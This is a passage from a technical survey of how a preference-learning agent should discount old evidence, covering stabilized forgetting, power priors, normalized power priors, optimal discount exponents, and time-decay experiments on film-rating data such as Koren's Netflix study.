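Suppose a batch of evidence arrives every period, and write Lᵢ for the likelihood of batch i and pₜ for the agent's posterior after batch t. Between batches the agent applies stabilized forgetting, the weighted geometric mean that Kulhavý and Zarrop derived in 1993, with the initial prior as its alternative distribution:

prior for period t+1 ∝ pₜ^λ π0^(1−λ)

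After t periods, the posterior is

pₜ ∝ π0 × L₁^(λ^(t−1)) × L₂^(λ^(t−2)) × … × Lₜ

This is the posterior from a power prior in which a batch of age k has the exponent λ^k.

The proof is by induction. After the first batch, the formula is Bayes' rule. Suppose it holds after batch t. Raising pₜ to the power λ multiplies every exponent by λ, so a batch that had exponent λ^k now has λ^(k+1), as the formula requires for a batch one period older. The same step cuts the exponent of π0 from 1 to λ, and the factor π0^(1−λ) restores it to 1. Bayes' rule then adds the new batch with exponent 1, so the formula also holds after batch t+1.

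Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues (2017) state this equivalence as a lemma in *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* and sketch a proof for two periods. They also note that when batches have constant size, the posterior's equivalent sample size approaches the batch size times the effective memory.

The two methods agree for the user who accepted 45 of 50 proposals and then fell silent. After 20 weeks at λ = 0.9, stabilized forgetting gave Beta(6.5, 1.6). A power prior treats the 50 answers as one old data set with exponent 0.9^20 = 0.122. It adds 0.122 × 45 = 5.5 and 0.122 × 5 = 0.6 to the parameters of the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which gives the same distribution. The borrowed sample size is about six answers.

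Plain exponential forgetting gives the old evidence the same exponents as a power prior, but it also discounts the initial prior, as seen in the cost function from Lai and Bernstein, so the two aren't equivalent. If the initial prior has a precision of 0.25, 20 rounds of forgetting at λ = 0.9 reduce it to 0.03, while a power prior keeps it at 0.25.

The equivalence also depends on the alternative distribution being the same as the agent's initial prior. If the agent starts with a uniform prior but uses a population average as the alternative, the old evidence still has exponents λ^k. But after t rounds of forgetting, the initial prior has exponent λ^t and the population average has exponent 1−λ^t. The belief that the agent combines with its evidence therefore changes over time, whereas in a power prior it is fixed.

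In other respects, the power prior is more flexible, because it can give an older batch a higher exponent than a newer one. Forgetting can't do this even if λ varies from week to week, because each round discounts everything that came before it. If a user asks for help with holiday plans every July, last July's choices may be a better guide to this July than January's, and a power prior lets the agent give last July's choices a higher exponent. To do this, the agent has to store each batch, or a summary of it, separately, whereas stabilized forgetting needs only the current belief and the initial prior.

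### The optimality theorem of 2003

Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha gave a justification for the power prior in 2003. Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, restate the theorem. The analyst considers two posteriors, one that ignores the old data and one that counts them in full:

p0 ∝ L(θ | D) π0(θ)

p1 ∝ L(θ | D) L(θ | D0) π0(θ)

The analyst then looks for the belief g that minimizes a weighted sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences from the two,

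(1−a0) D(g‖p0) + a0 D(g‖p1)

The solution is the weighted geometric mean p0^(1−a0) p1^a0. The initial prior and the likelihood of the new data appear in both posteriors, so the exponents of each add up to 1. The likelihood of the old data appears only in p1, so its exponent is a0. The result is exactly the posterior from the power prior, and *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) notes that it is the only minimizer.

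Kulhavý and Zarrop had solved the same minimization problem ten years earlier. Before any new data arrive, p1 is the posterior from the old evidence and p0 is the initial prior, which is their alternative distribution. With a0 in place of λ, the two criteria are identical. The only difference is that they averaged the beliefs before the new evidence arrived, while the 2003 theorem averages them afterwards. Both orders give the same result, because multiplying both beliefs by the same likelihood also multiplies their geometric mean by it.

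Kárný and Andrýsek's objection to stabilized forgetting, that it puts the arguments of the divergence in the wrong order, therefore applies equally to the power prior. Reversing the order gives a mixture of the two posteriors, (1−a0)p0 + a0p1. In the example with 50 old ratings and 10 new ones, p0 peaks at 7.0 and p1 at 4.5. At a0 = 0.5, the mixture keeps both peaks, which suits an agent that doesn't know whether the user has changed. The power prior has a single peak at 4.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.17, so it makes the agent confident in a compromise that neither posterior supports.

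Kimura and Bondell connect the two solutions by replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a family of divergences. As the family's parameter changes, the solution moves from the geometric mean to the mixture, and they prove that a posterior with one peak can become one with two along the way. They argue that the usual version is too sensitive to outliers and to conflict between old and new data. However, their formula combines p0 and p1 without first rescaling each so that its probabilities add up to 1. This doesn't affect the geometric mean, but elsewhere in the family it makes the result depend on the units of the data. An agent that recorded ratings out of 100 instead of 10 would borrow a different amount from the same user's old ratings.

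The theorem also assumes a fixed exponent a0, so it can't be used to choose the exponent's size. Every value between 0 and 1 is optimal for its own pair of weights. In the example, the estimates of 7.0, 6.0 and 4.5 all come from posteriors that are optimal in this sense, although at most one of the estimates can be right. Reznik (2026) writes in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* that the 2003 result settled the form of partial borrowing and left the amount open.

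### Two studies from one population

To choose the exponent, an analyst needs an assumption about how much the old θ differs from the new one. Chen and Ibrahim took theirs from hierarchical models, the standard way to combine studies. In such a model, the old study has its own parameter, θ_old, and both θ_old and θ come from a bell curve with an unknown mean and variance τ². The variance τ² measures how much studies differ.

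Their formula follows from adding up variances. The average of the n0 old observations misses θ_old by an error with variance σ²/n0. The difference between θ_old and θ has variance 2τ², because each lies at its own independent distance from the common mean. As evidence about θ, the old average therefore has variance σ²/n0 + 2τ². The power prior assigns it a variance of σ²/(a0n0). The two are equal if

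a0 = 1 / (1 + 2n0τ²/σ²)

Chen and Ibrahim prove that with this exponent, the power prior and the hierarchical model give the same posterior for θ. The result requires known variances and flat priors, both for θ in the power prior and for the common mean in the hierarchical model.

If the studies don't differ, τ² is zero and the exponent is 1. Otherwise the exponent falls as n0 grows. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, a single old observation has an exponent of 0.67, while 50 old observations have an exponent of 0.04 and together count for 1.9 fresh ones. The borrowed sample size can never exceed σ²/(2τ²), which is 2 here. Chen and Ibrahim consider this limit desirable, since an old study shouldn't dominate the new one merely by being large.

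They also derive the exponents for several old studies. Let wₕ = 1/(1 + nₕτ²/σ²), where nₕ is the size of study h. With H old studies, their formula simplifies to

a0ₕ = wₕ / (H + 1 − Σwᵢ)

so the exponent for each study depends on all the others. If the 50 observations come from five studies of ten, each exponent is 0.0625 and the borrowed sample size rises from 1.9 to 3.1. Five studies reveal more about the population than one study of the same total size. Even an unlimited number of large studies would count for only σ²/τ² = 4 observations, because they reveal the common mean exactly but not how far θ lies from it.

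With several parameters, a single exponent reproduces the hierarchical model only if the covariance matrix for differences between studies is proportional to the covariance matrix of the old study's estimates. This is a strong condition, because the parameters that the old study measured most precisely must also be the ones that vary least between studies. Preferences needn't follow this pattern. For example, the user with the new job may have rated detail and tone equally often, but only the preference for detail changed.

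When the condition fails, Chen and Ibrahim suggest using an average exponent as a guide, which is how they arrived at 0.415 for the AIDS trials. The hierarchical model gave a treatment coefficient of −0.336 with a standard deviation of 0.184, close to the −0.344 and 0.196 from the power prior. But two trials provide only one difference per coefficient from which to estimate τ². The posterior standard deviations of these variances were four to seven times their means, so the guide value depends heavily on the prior that Chen and Ibrahim chose for them.

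### One old batch under random drift

The hierarchical model takes no account of dates. It treats a study from last month and one from ten years ago as equally relevant, which is a poor assumption for preferences that drift. We can derive a counterpart for drift by the same argument; the formula below is our own derivation and does not come from Chen and Ibrahim. Suppose the user gave n0 ratings in one week, k weeks ago, and θ has followed a random walk since then with variance q² per week. The average of the old ratings has variance σ²/n0 around the old θ, and the drift since then adds kq². Setting the sum equal to σ²/(a0n0) gives

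a0 = 1 / (1 + kq²n0/σ²)

This is the hierarchical formula with kq² in place of 2τ². With q = 0.1, σ = 1 and k = 20, the exponent is 0.83 for a batch of one old rating and 0.09 for a batch of fifty. Exponential forgetting with λ = 0.9 gives an exponent of 0.9^20 = 0.12 in both cases. The table shows the results when the agent combines the old batch with five fresh ratings under a flat initial prior.

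| Old ratings | a0 under drift | Borrowed sample size | Expected squared error | Borrowed with a0 = 0.12 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.171 | 0.1 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.133 | 0.6 | 0.164 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.105 | 6.1 | 0.107 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.101 | 61 | 0.174 |

The right exponent depends on the size of the batch because averaging reduces the random errors in the ratings but not the drift. Every rating is about the same old θ, so all are out of date by the same amount. With one old rating, the noise variance is 1 and the drift variance is 0.2, so the rating is nearly as good as a fresh one. With fifty ratings, the noise variance of their average is 0.02, but the drift variance is still 0.2. Using a fixed exponent of 0.12 amounts to treating staleness as extra independent random error in each rating, which would average out in a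 large batch.

With fifty ratings, the fixed exponent happens to be close to the right one, and the error is only 2% higher. With five, the error is 23% higher because the agent discards evidence that is still useful. With 500, the error is 73% higher, and the agent is also badly overconfident, reporting a variance of 0.015 when its expected squared error is 0.174.

The exponent also depends on evidence from other dates. Suppose the user gave 50 ratings 20 weeks ago and another 50 ratings 10 weeks ago. Alone, the older batch would have an exponent of 0.09 and count for 4.5 fresh ratings, and the newer batch would count for 8.3. Together they count for only 8.5, and the right exponent for the older batch falls to 0.02. This is because the newer batch already gives a fairly precise estimate of θ ten weeks ago, and neither batch contains information about the drift since then.

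For the same reason, applying the single-batch formula separately to every rating in a weekly stream would be a mistake. It would give a rating from 20 weeks ago an exponent of 0.83, as though the more recent ratings didn't exist. The Kalman filter instead discounts the agent's whole belief at each gap. If the precision is R before a gap of k weeks, the filter multiplies it by

1 / (1 + kq²R)

This is the exponent derived above, with the total precision R replacing n0/σ². With weekly ratings, R settles at 10.5 and k is 1, so the factor is 1/(1 + 0.01 × 10.5) = 0.905. This is the best forgetting factor found earlier for this rate of drift.

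A single λ may not suit all of a user's preferences, even if they drift at the same rate. If a user rated the detail of replies fifty times in one week and the humour of replies once, an agent with λ = 0.9 would discount the detail ratings by about the right amount over the next 20 weeks, but the humour rating far too much.

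## How large the discount exponent should be, 2006 to 2026

An agent that doesn't know how much a user has changed could try to learn the discount exponent from the evidence. When new answers agree with old ones, it would count the old ones more, and when they conflict, it would count them less. Ibrahim and Chen proposed a way to do this in 2000. They gave a0 a prior of its own, π(a0), and multiplied it by the power prior:

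π(θ, a0 | D0) ∝ L(θ | D0)^a0 π0(θ) π(a0)

This joint prior has a flaw that the version with a fixed exponent doesn't have.

### A constant that changes the answer

Suppose a user accepted 45 of 50 old proposals and 9 of 10 new ones, a rate of 90% in both cases. If p is the probability that the user accepts a proposal, the agent can write the likelihood of the old answers as the probability of their exact sequence, p^45(1−p)^5, or as the probability of 45 acceptances in any order, which is 2,118,760 times as large. Both versions contain the same information about p, and with a fixed discount exponent a0, the extra factor cancels when the agent normalizes its belief about p.

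If a0 is unknown, the factor becomes 2,118,760^a0, which increases with a0 and so acts like evidence for a high exponent. With uniform priors for p and a0, the mean of the learned exponent is 0.06 if the agent uses the exact sequence and 0.30 if it uses the count.

The corrected power prior came from environmental statistics. *A Modified Bayesian Power Prior Approach with Applications in Water Quality Evaluation* (2005), a dissertation at Virginia Tech, dealt with water-monitoring samples that were too small to support firm conclusions alone. Duan, Ye and Smith published the corrected prior in *Evaluating water quality using power priors to incorporate historical information* (2006). In *A note on the power prior* (2009), Neuenschwander, Branson and Spiegelhalter showed medical statisticians that the standard way of estimating the discount exponent, a0, was inappropriate, and recommended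 either a modified power prior or a different method.

The correction is to divide by the total area under the discounted prior, which depends on a0:

π(θ, a0 | D0) = [L(θ | D0)^a0 π0(θ) / C(a0)] × π(a0)

C(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D0)^a0 π0(θ) dθ

In the normalized power prior, any constant in the likelihood appears in both the numerator and the denominator, C(a0), so it cancels. For the user with 90% acceptance, the mean exponent is 0.54 with or without such a constant.

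*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* shows how much the constant can matter in practice. In a vaccine study with 592 people in the current control group and 1,236 in earlier ones, the joint prior gave a mean exponent of 0.001 with one form of the likelihood and 0.166 with the other, while the normalized version gave 0.482. In a test of whether a river site in Virginia met an acidity standard, multiplying the likelihood by a large arbitrary constant raised the probability that the site met the standard from 0.2% to 59%. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, some constant always makes zero the most probable exponent, however well the data sets agree.

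### What the learned exponent responds to

Dividing by C(a0) turns the discounted old evidence into a proper forecast of the new evidence. The posterior for a0 is then its prior multiplied by the probability that this forecast gave to what happened. For ratings with bell-curve errors and a flat initial prior, the forecast for the average of n new ratings is centred on the old average and has variance

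σ²/n + σ²/(a0n0)

A low exponent makes the forecast vague, which helps if the new average is far from the old one and hurts if it is close.

The agent has 50 old ratings that average 4 and 10 new ones that average 7, with σ = 1. With a uniform prior for a0, the learned exponent has a mean of about 0.007, so the 50 old ratings together count for less than half of one new rating. The estimate is 6.9, compared with 4.5 under full pooling. The method therefore handles an abrupt change of this size well, without anyone telling the agent that the user started a new job.

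### Why perfect agreement doesn't earn full weight

The method is much less decisive when nothing has changed. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, studied the case in which the new average exactly equals the old one. The distance between the averages is then zero, and only the width of the forecast matters. The posterior for a0 is proportional to

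π(a0) × √(a0 / (a0 + n/n0))

The square root rises too slowly to favour full pooling strongly. It makes an exponent of 1 at most 1.41 times as probable, relative to the prior, as an exponent of 0.5. Adding data doesn't strengthen the preference, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the sample sizes. A million old ratings and a million new ones with the same average give the same posterior for a0 as ten of each.

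Pawel and colleagues prove that if the prior for a0 is Beta(p, q), the posterior can at best approach Beta(p + ½, q). If the prior is uniform, this limit has a mean of 0.6. Their proof covers normally distributed data with known variance and a flat initial prior, including linear regression, and the result holds approximately for yes-or-no data. They conjecture that other models have the same problem.

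One example uses two trials that compared fidaxomicin and vancomycin for a bowel infection. The trials had 629 and 535 patients, with risk ratios of 1.17 and 1.16. Despite this close match, the posterior for the discount exponent a0 hardly differed from the uniform prior.

The likely reason is that two data sets provide only one difference from which to judge how much θ varies, however many ratings each contains. The guide value for the AIDS trials was so uncertain for the same reason.

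*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* proves that the most probable exponent is 1 when the data sets agree and the prior for a0 doesn't decrease. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because the density is so flat that most of the probability lies well below the peak at 1.

An agent could therefore use the most probable exponent instead of the whole distribution. Pawel and colleagues mention an empirical Bayes rule of this kind, which permits complete pooling, and *ANPP* (2024) describes a family of related rules that set a0 from the agreement between old and new data. But small samples often agree by chance. With 50 old ratings and 10 new ones, picking the most probable exponent leads to full pooling whenever the averages differ by less than 0.35 points. That happens 68% of the time if θ hasn't changed and 48% of the time if it has moved by 0.35 points. If θ has moved further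 than that, ignoring the old ratings is better than full pooling.

The loss from incomplete pooling is also modest. With 50 old and 10 new ratings that agree exactly, the mean exponent is 0.55. An agent that always used 0.55 for an unchanged preference would have an expected squared error of 0.018, against 0.017 with full pooling. The effect on its stated confidence would be larger, because it would report a variance of about 0.027.

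### Why any lasting difference drives the exponent to zero

Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, extended the analysis to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression and so can describe choices between two replies. They assume a beta prior for a0. As both data sets grow in a fixed ratio, the posterior for a0 concentrates at zero if the old and new estimates differ by any fixed amount, however small, but it doesn't concentrate at one even if the data sets match exactly.

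The collapse is less serious than it sounds, because a0 multiplies a growing number of old observations. The table shows results for old and new averages that differ by half a point, with σ = 1 and a uniform prior for a0.

| Old ratings, with as many new ones | Mean of the learned exponent | Borrowed sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 12 |

As ratings accumulate, the exponent keeps falling, but the borrowed sample size settles at 12. With ten old and ten new ratings, a half-point difference could easily be chance, so the agent hardly discounts the old ones. With a thousand of each, the agent is certain that the user has changed and gives each old rating almost no weight.

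The posterior for the discount exponent a0 also depends on the number of parameters. For p parameters, equal sample sizes and exact agreement, Shen and colleagues find that it is proportional to π(a0) × (a0/(a0 + 1))^(p/2). With a uniform prior, its mean is 0.58 for one parameter and 0.87 for twenty, because agreement on twenty preferences is stronger evidence than agreement on one. But exact agreement on all twenty is much less likely, and a single shared exponent can't discount one changed preference without discounting the rest.

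Moderate changes in a person's preferences put an agent most at risk, because they are large enough to bias its estimate but too small for it to detect. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* simulated 30 new yes-or-no answers and between 15 and 60 old ones. When the old and new acceptance probabilities were close, the error was about as low as with full pooling. The error rose as the probabilities moved apart, then fell back to the level of an agent that ignores the old data once the difference was obvious.

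### Priors tuned to a tolerable difference

A uniform prior for a0 borrows too little from the old data when the old and new data agree, so Shen and colleagues tune the prior. The designer first chooses the largest tolerable difference between the old and new averages. The method then uses two imaginary new data sets, one whose average matches the old average and one whose average differs from it by the chosen amount. It selects the beta prior that brings the posterior for a0 close to Beta(10, 1), which is concentrated near one, in the first case and close to Beta(1, 10), which is concentrated near zero, in the second. Closeness is a weighted sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences. An alternative criterion is to minimize the mean squared error of the estimate, averaged over the same two cases.

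With 30 old and 30 new ratings and σ = 1, a tolerable difference of 1 point leads to a Beta(1, 0.4) prior, with a mean of 0.71. A tolerable difference of 1.5 points leads to a Beta(2.6, 0.5) prior, with a mean of 0.84. When the old and new averages match, these priors reduce the variance of the estimate to 0.019 and 0.018, close to the 0.017 from full pooling.

This tuning increases the error when the preference has changed. Suppose the old ratings average 1.5 and the new ones 2.5. The estimate is 2.36 with the first prior, 2.19 with the second, and 2.0 with full pooling. An agent tuned to tolerate 1.5 points therefore has more than half the error of an agent that never forgets, even though the averages differ by nearly four standard errors. The tuned prior also depends on the sample sizes, so an agent would need a new one as ratings accumulate.

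For most models, including models of choices between replies, C(a0) has no simple formula. In *On the Computation of Normalized Power Priors*, Chen and Lu (2026) estimate it by using standard Bayesian software to fit the flawed joint prior to the old data alone. This works because, if a0 has a uniform prior, its sampled values have a density proportional to C(a0). Chen and Lu warn that underestimating C(a0) at high exponents gives the old data too much weight.

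### The best exponent for a known difference

In August 2026, Reznik asked which exponent would give the best forecasts if the size of the change were known, rather than what can be learned about a0 from the data.

Before each new answer, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible answers. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, measured in nats. Reznik compares the agent's total loss over N new answers with that of a forecaster who knows the current θ. An excess of one nat means the agent gave the full set of answers a probability about 2.7 times lower than the forecaster did.

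Let d be the number of parameters and N0 the number of old observations. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation from the old distribution to the current one. If the new observations far outnumber the borrowed ones, the expected excess loss is approximately

(d/2) ln(N / (a0N0)) + a0(N0D + d/2) − d/2

plus a term that doesn't depend on a0.

The formula follows from the standard result that a Bayesian forecaster's excess loss falls as its prior puts more density on the true θ. The power prior is roughly a bell curve centred on the old estimate. A higher exponent makes the curve narrower and taller, which reduces the first term. But the current θ lies some distance from the centre, and a higher exponent also makes the density fall more steeply over that distance.

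How far down it lies depends on how much better the old data fit their own estimate than they fit the current θ. On average, this gap in log-likelihood has two parts:

- N0D is the bias. Each old observation favours the old θ over the current one by D on average.
- d/2 is the noise. The old estimate also fits the random errors in the old data, so on average its log-likelihood is d/2 higher than that of the true old θ.

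The exponent multiplies both. Setting the derivative with respect to a0 to zero gives N0D + d/2 = d/(2a0), and therefore

a0* = d / (2N0D + d)

In terms of the borrowed sample size E* = a0*N0, this becomes

1/E* = 1/N0 + 2D/d

If nothing has changed, D is zero and the agent should pool everything. Otherwise the borrowed sample size can't exceed d/(2D), however many old observations there are.

For ratings with normally distributed errors, a change of δ points gives D = δ²/(2σ²), and the best exponent is 1/(1 + n0δ²/σ²). Chen and Ibrahim's 2006 formula has the same form with 2τ² in place of δ², and the formula for a single old batch under random drift has kq² there. This form therefore predates Reznik's paper, which extends it to many other models and to a fixed difference. Minimizing the expected squared error for the average of ratings with normal errors gives exactly the same exponent,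 although Reznik expects squared error to lead to a different constant.

### An acceptance rate that rose from 30% to 50%

Reznik checks the formula by exact calculation for yes-or-no data, and one of his cases translates directly into preferences. Suppose a user accepted 30% of proposals when the agent collected 200 old answers, and now accepts 50%. Then

D = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.0823

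and a0* = 1/(2 × 200 × 0.0823 + 1) = 0.03. The 200 old answers count for about 6 fresh ones. The exact optimum is slightly lower, at 0.026.

Over 4,096 new answers, the excess loss is 3.2 nats at the best exponent and 17.2 nats with full pooling. The fully pooled agent adapts slowly because the old answers outnumber the early new ones. After 200 new proposals, half of them accepted, it still estimates the acceptance rate at 40%, while the agent with the best exponent estimates 49%.

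An agent that discards the old answers has an excess loss of about 3.9 nats, according to the standard formula for Reznik's initial prior. Good discounting reduces this loss by 0.7 nats, whereas full pooling increases it by 13. For a change this large, most of the benefit comes from not trusting the old answers too much.

The less the person's preference has changed, the more the old answers should count. If the old rate was 40%, they should count as at most about 25 answers, and if it was 45%, about 100. With 1,000 old answers at 45%, the best exponent is 0.09.

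### How the learned exponent compares

Reznik uses his formula to reassess the theorem of Shen and colleagues. He thinks the collapse to zero is correct, because the best exponent also tends to zero as the old data grow, but he considers the failure to reach one under full agreement a real loss.

The first point holds for the rate of the collapse but not for the amount. In the half-point example, the best borrowed sample size is at most 4 ratings, but the agent with a uniform prior for a0 borrows 12 on average, even though its most probable exponent corresponds to 4. The tuned priors also borrow too much. With 30 ratings on each side and a true change of one point, the best estimate would be 2.47, but they give 2.36 and 2.19. These gaps arise partly because the agent has to discover the change, so it can't be expected to match one that already knows it.

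By Reznik's formula, using an exponent of 0.6 when nothing has changed loses only 0.06 nats per parameter. Pawel's theorem is therefore a bigger problem for someone who wants to interpret the learned exponent than for an agent that only forecasts what a user will accept.

### How precisely the agent must know D

Reznik describes the optimum as flat. Multiplying the best exponent by c raises the loss by (d/2)(c − 1 − ln c) nats, which is 0.15 nats per parameter for c = 2 and 0.10 for c = ½. He concludes that an estimate of D correct to an order of magnitude is enough to bring the loss within a fraction of a nat of its minimum.

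By his own formula, this is true only if the estimate is too high. In the acceptance example, an agent that overestimates D tenfold loses about 0.7 nats, the same as if it had discarded the old answers. An agent that underestimates D tenfold uses an exponent of 0.23 and loses about 2.4 nats, which is worse than discarding them. An agent that is unsure how much a user has changed should therefore assume a fairly large change.

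### Discounting everything or keeping a subset

An agent could also get six answers' worth of evidence from the 200 old answers by keeping six at full weight and deleting the rest. Reznik proves that discounting the whole set is better, by an amount that approaches d/2 nats as the old data grow. In the acceptance example, the advantage is about 0.5 nats. Keeping six answers at random gives an excess loss of about 3.8, barely below the 3.9 from keeping none.

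The two methods have the same bias but different noise. The acceptance rate has a standard deviation of 0.19 when computed from six answers and 0.03 when computed from 200. Discounting reduces the influence of the old average without making it noisier.

The same holds for squared error. Suppose an agent has 10 new ratings and 50 old ones, and θ has moved by half a point. Its expected squared error is 0.100 if it ignores the old ratings and 0.190 if it pools them in full. Keeping three old ratings, the best number to keep, reduces the error to 0.090, while discounting all 50 reduces it to 0.073.

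This comparison assumes that all the old ratings are equally out of date. If θ was already drifting while the old ratings came in, the latest ones are closer to the current preference than the earliest. Keeping only the most recent ratings then reduces the bias as well as the amount of evidence, and Reznik's theorem doesn't establish which method is better.

### Whether the exponent should decay

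Reznik proves that when the old and current rates differ only slightly, borrowing heavily while new answers are scarce and lowering the exponent as they accumulate gains nothing to leading order. To that order, the same exponent is best for forecasting the tenth new answer and the thousandth. In an exact calculation with 1,000 old answers at 30% and a current rate of 50%, the best borrowed sample size was 6.00 at every length of new record he checked, from 8 to 512 answers.

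Ordinary updating already reduces the influence of the old data. If the old data count as 6 answers, they make up 38% of the evidence after 10 new answers and 6% after 100. Lowering the exponent as well would discount them twice.

This result concerns one fixed difference between an old θ and a current one, as with a user who changed jobs once and has wanted the same thing ever since. Reznik notes that when the current parameter keeps drifting, new observations also go out of date, and it becomes rational to discount them too. A constant exponent on last year's ratings does not discount last month's ratings, which are already slightly stale. For steady drift, the agent still needs a forgetting factor or a Kalman filter.

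### Where the size of the change would come from

The agent also needs a value for D, and Reznik leaves open how to learn it within the procedure. The ratings are a poor source. If the true change is half a point, δ² is 0.25, but an unbiased estimate of it from the averages of 50 old ratings and 10 new ones has a standard deviation of 0.39. The estimate is zero or negative about one time in three, which would lead the agent to pool all the ratings. With 100 new ratings the estimate is better, but even the best use of the old ratings then lowers the expected squared error by less than 4%.

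Reznik suggests estimating D from the spread among several historical studies. For preferences, an agent could use the typical change between earlier batches of the same user's ratings, or between batches of other users' ratings. Because this is an average, the agent would still borrow too much from the old ratings of a user who has just changed a great deal, and too little from those of a user who hasn't changed.

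The formula rests on a single-author preprint by Reznik. The analysis is most complete for categorical data, such as acceptances and refusals, where exact calculations put the best exponent within 2% to 11% of the predicted one. For other smooth models, the argument relies on large-sample approximations that require many borrowed observations and far more new ones. An assistant with twenty old choices and ten new ones meets neither condition.

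## Time discounts tried on ratings and choices, 2005 to 2023

The first large tests of time discounting on people's tastes came from recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products based on past behaviour. The results appear to conflict. Exponential decay improved predictions in a small study in 2005, but made them worse in 2009 on a set of more than 100 million ratings.

### Decaying old film ratings

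Ding and Li (2005), in *Time Weight Collaborative Filtering*, describe a man who used to like thrillers. Three years ago he gave *The 39 Steps* the top score of 5, and last month he gave *The Bourne Identity* a 2. The usual item-based method predicts his rating of a new thriller by averaging his ratings of similar films, weighting each by its similarity to the new one. It computes similarity from other people's ratings. If both films are equally similar to the new one, the prediction is 3.5.

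Ding and Li multiply each weight by e^(−t/T0), where t is the rating's age in days. At T0 = 200, the slowest decay they tried, a three-year-old rating has 0.4% of a new one's weight, and the prediction falls to 2.0. They call T0 a half-life, but the weight after T0 days is 37%, not 50%. Their range of 10 to 200 days corresponds to weekly forgetting factors from 0.50 to 0.97.

Since the method divides by the total weight, only differences in age between ratings matter. If the man stopped rating films for three years, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the prediction would stay the same.

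People's tastes change at different speeds, so Ding and Li also fitted a separate T0 for each user and each cluster of similar films. They chose the value that best predicted each of the user's ratings from the others. This reduced the average error in all 15 of their comparisons with the undecayed method, by 0.1% to 31%. The table shows the error in predicting each user's newest rating in GroupLens, one of their two data sets, where ratings are on a five-point scale.

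| Training users | No decay | T0 = 10 days | T0 = 200 days | Personal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.851 | 0.863 |
| 60 | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.787 | 0.779 |
| 200 | 0.851 | 0.717 | 0.816 | 0.789 |

The fastest decay was the worst of the five fixed rates with 30 training users but the best with 60 or 200. Adding training users doesn't change how fast people's tastes drift, so the best rate must partly reflect something else, such as noise in a small test. With 200 training users, the fixed rate of 10 days had a 9% lower error than the personal rate, which Ding and Li describe as always close to optimal.

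### Koren's result on Netflix ratings

*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) used far more data, from a set of over 100 million dated ratings that Netflix had released for a public contest to improve its recommendations. About 480,000 customers had given these ratings, from one to five stars, over six years. The average customer had rated 208 films on 40 different days, and each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings.

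Koren tried exponential decay at different rates on two kinds of model. Predictions improved as he weakened the decay and were best with no decay. He does not give error figures for the separate rates. In a 2009 blog post, *Time effects in recommendations*, Greg Linden called the paper's conclusions surprising because recommender systems commonly favoured recent activity.

The customers did change their tastes and their use of the star scale. Koren argues that old ratings are still useful, partly because much of an old preference persists and partly because the ratings help the program learn how films relate to one another. If someone loved two films in the same week of 2001, that is evidence that the films appeal to the same taste, even if the person has since lost it.

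The best memory length also depends on the number of parameters. Suppose the drift in the weekly example is spread evenly over 16 independent parameters instead of one. For a given λ, the squared stale bias in a typical prediction stays the same, but the estimation noise is about 16 times as large because the agent must estimate 16 numbers. The best effective memory is then about four times as long, 40 ratings instead of 10. Koren's models describe each customer's taste with between 10 and 200 numbers, so discarding ratings adds a lot of estimation noise.

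The makeup of the test set may have added to this. In another article on the contest, Koren notes that the held-out data include many more ratings from people who rate few films than the training data do. These people have the least evidence to lose when old ratings are discounted.

### Separating lasting changes from passing ones

Koren kept every rating at full weight and put the changes into the model. His starting point predicts a rating as

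r = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵀp

where μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is the film's general popularity and bᵤ is the user's generosity. The vectors q and p describe the film's traits and the user's tastes. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above it and Joe rates films 0.3 below it, the prediction is 3.9 before Joe's tastes come in.

The new model gives each film a separate popularity for each period of about ten weeks. A user's generosity on day t has three parts:

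bᵤ(t) = bᵤ + αᵤ dev(t) + bᵤ,ₜ

The first part is constant. The second is a gradual drift. Its dev(t) is the number of days between t and the user's average rating date, raised to the power 0.4, with a minus sign if t is earlier. The third part applies to a single day. Each of the user's tastes in p has the same three parts, while the film's traits in q stay fixed.

To compare these parts, Koren first left out p and q. With constant terms, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.9799 stars. Letting film popularity change over time reduced it to 0.9771, adding gradual drift in generosity reduced it to 0.9731, and adding the one-day terms reduced it to 0.9605. The one-day terms accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

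The 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains that these one-day terms help prediction by cleaning the old evidence, even though they are zero on a future day with no ratings yet. If a user gave unusually high ratings one evening, the model attributes the excess to that evening, perhaps to a good mood, and not to a lasting taste. The article also mentions that many test ratings fall on days with no other rating by the same user, which implies that some fall on days with other ratings. The one-day term helps predict those directly, but an agent predicting next month's preferences wouldn't get that part of the gain.

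With tastes included and 200 numbers per user, the time-dependent model reduced the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799, or 1.3%. That reduction equals about 12% of the gap between Netflix's own system, which had an error of 0.9514, and the team that won the contest after almost three years, which reached 0.8554. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing tastes, because the new model also let popularity and generosity change. Koren describes shifts in taste as the hardest effects to capture. Charles Elkan, a judge for the contest, told Communications of the ACM that Koren's paper was the first to do a good job of modelling such effects mathematically.

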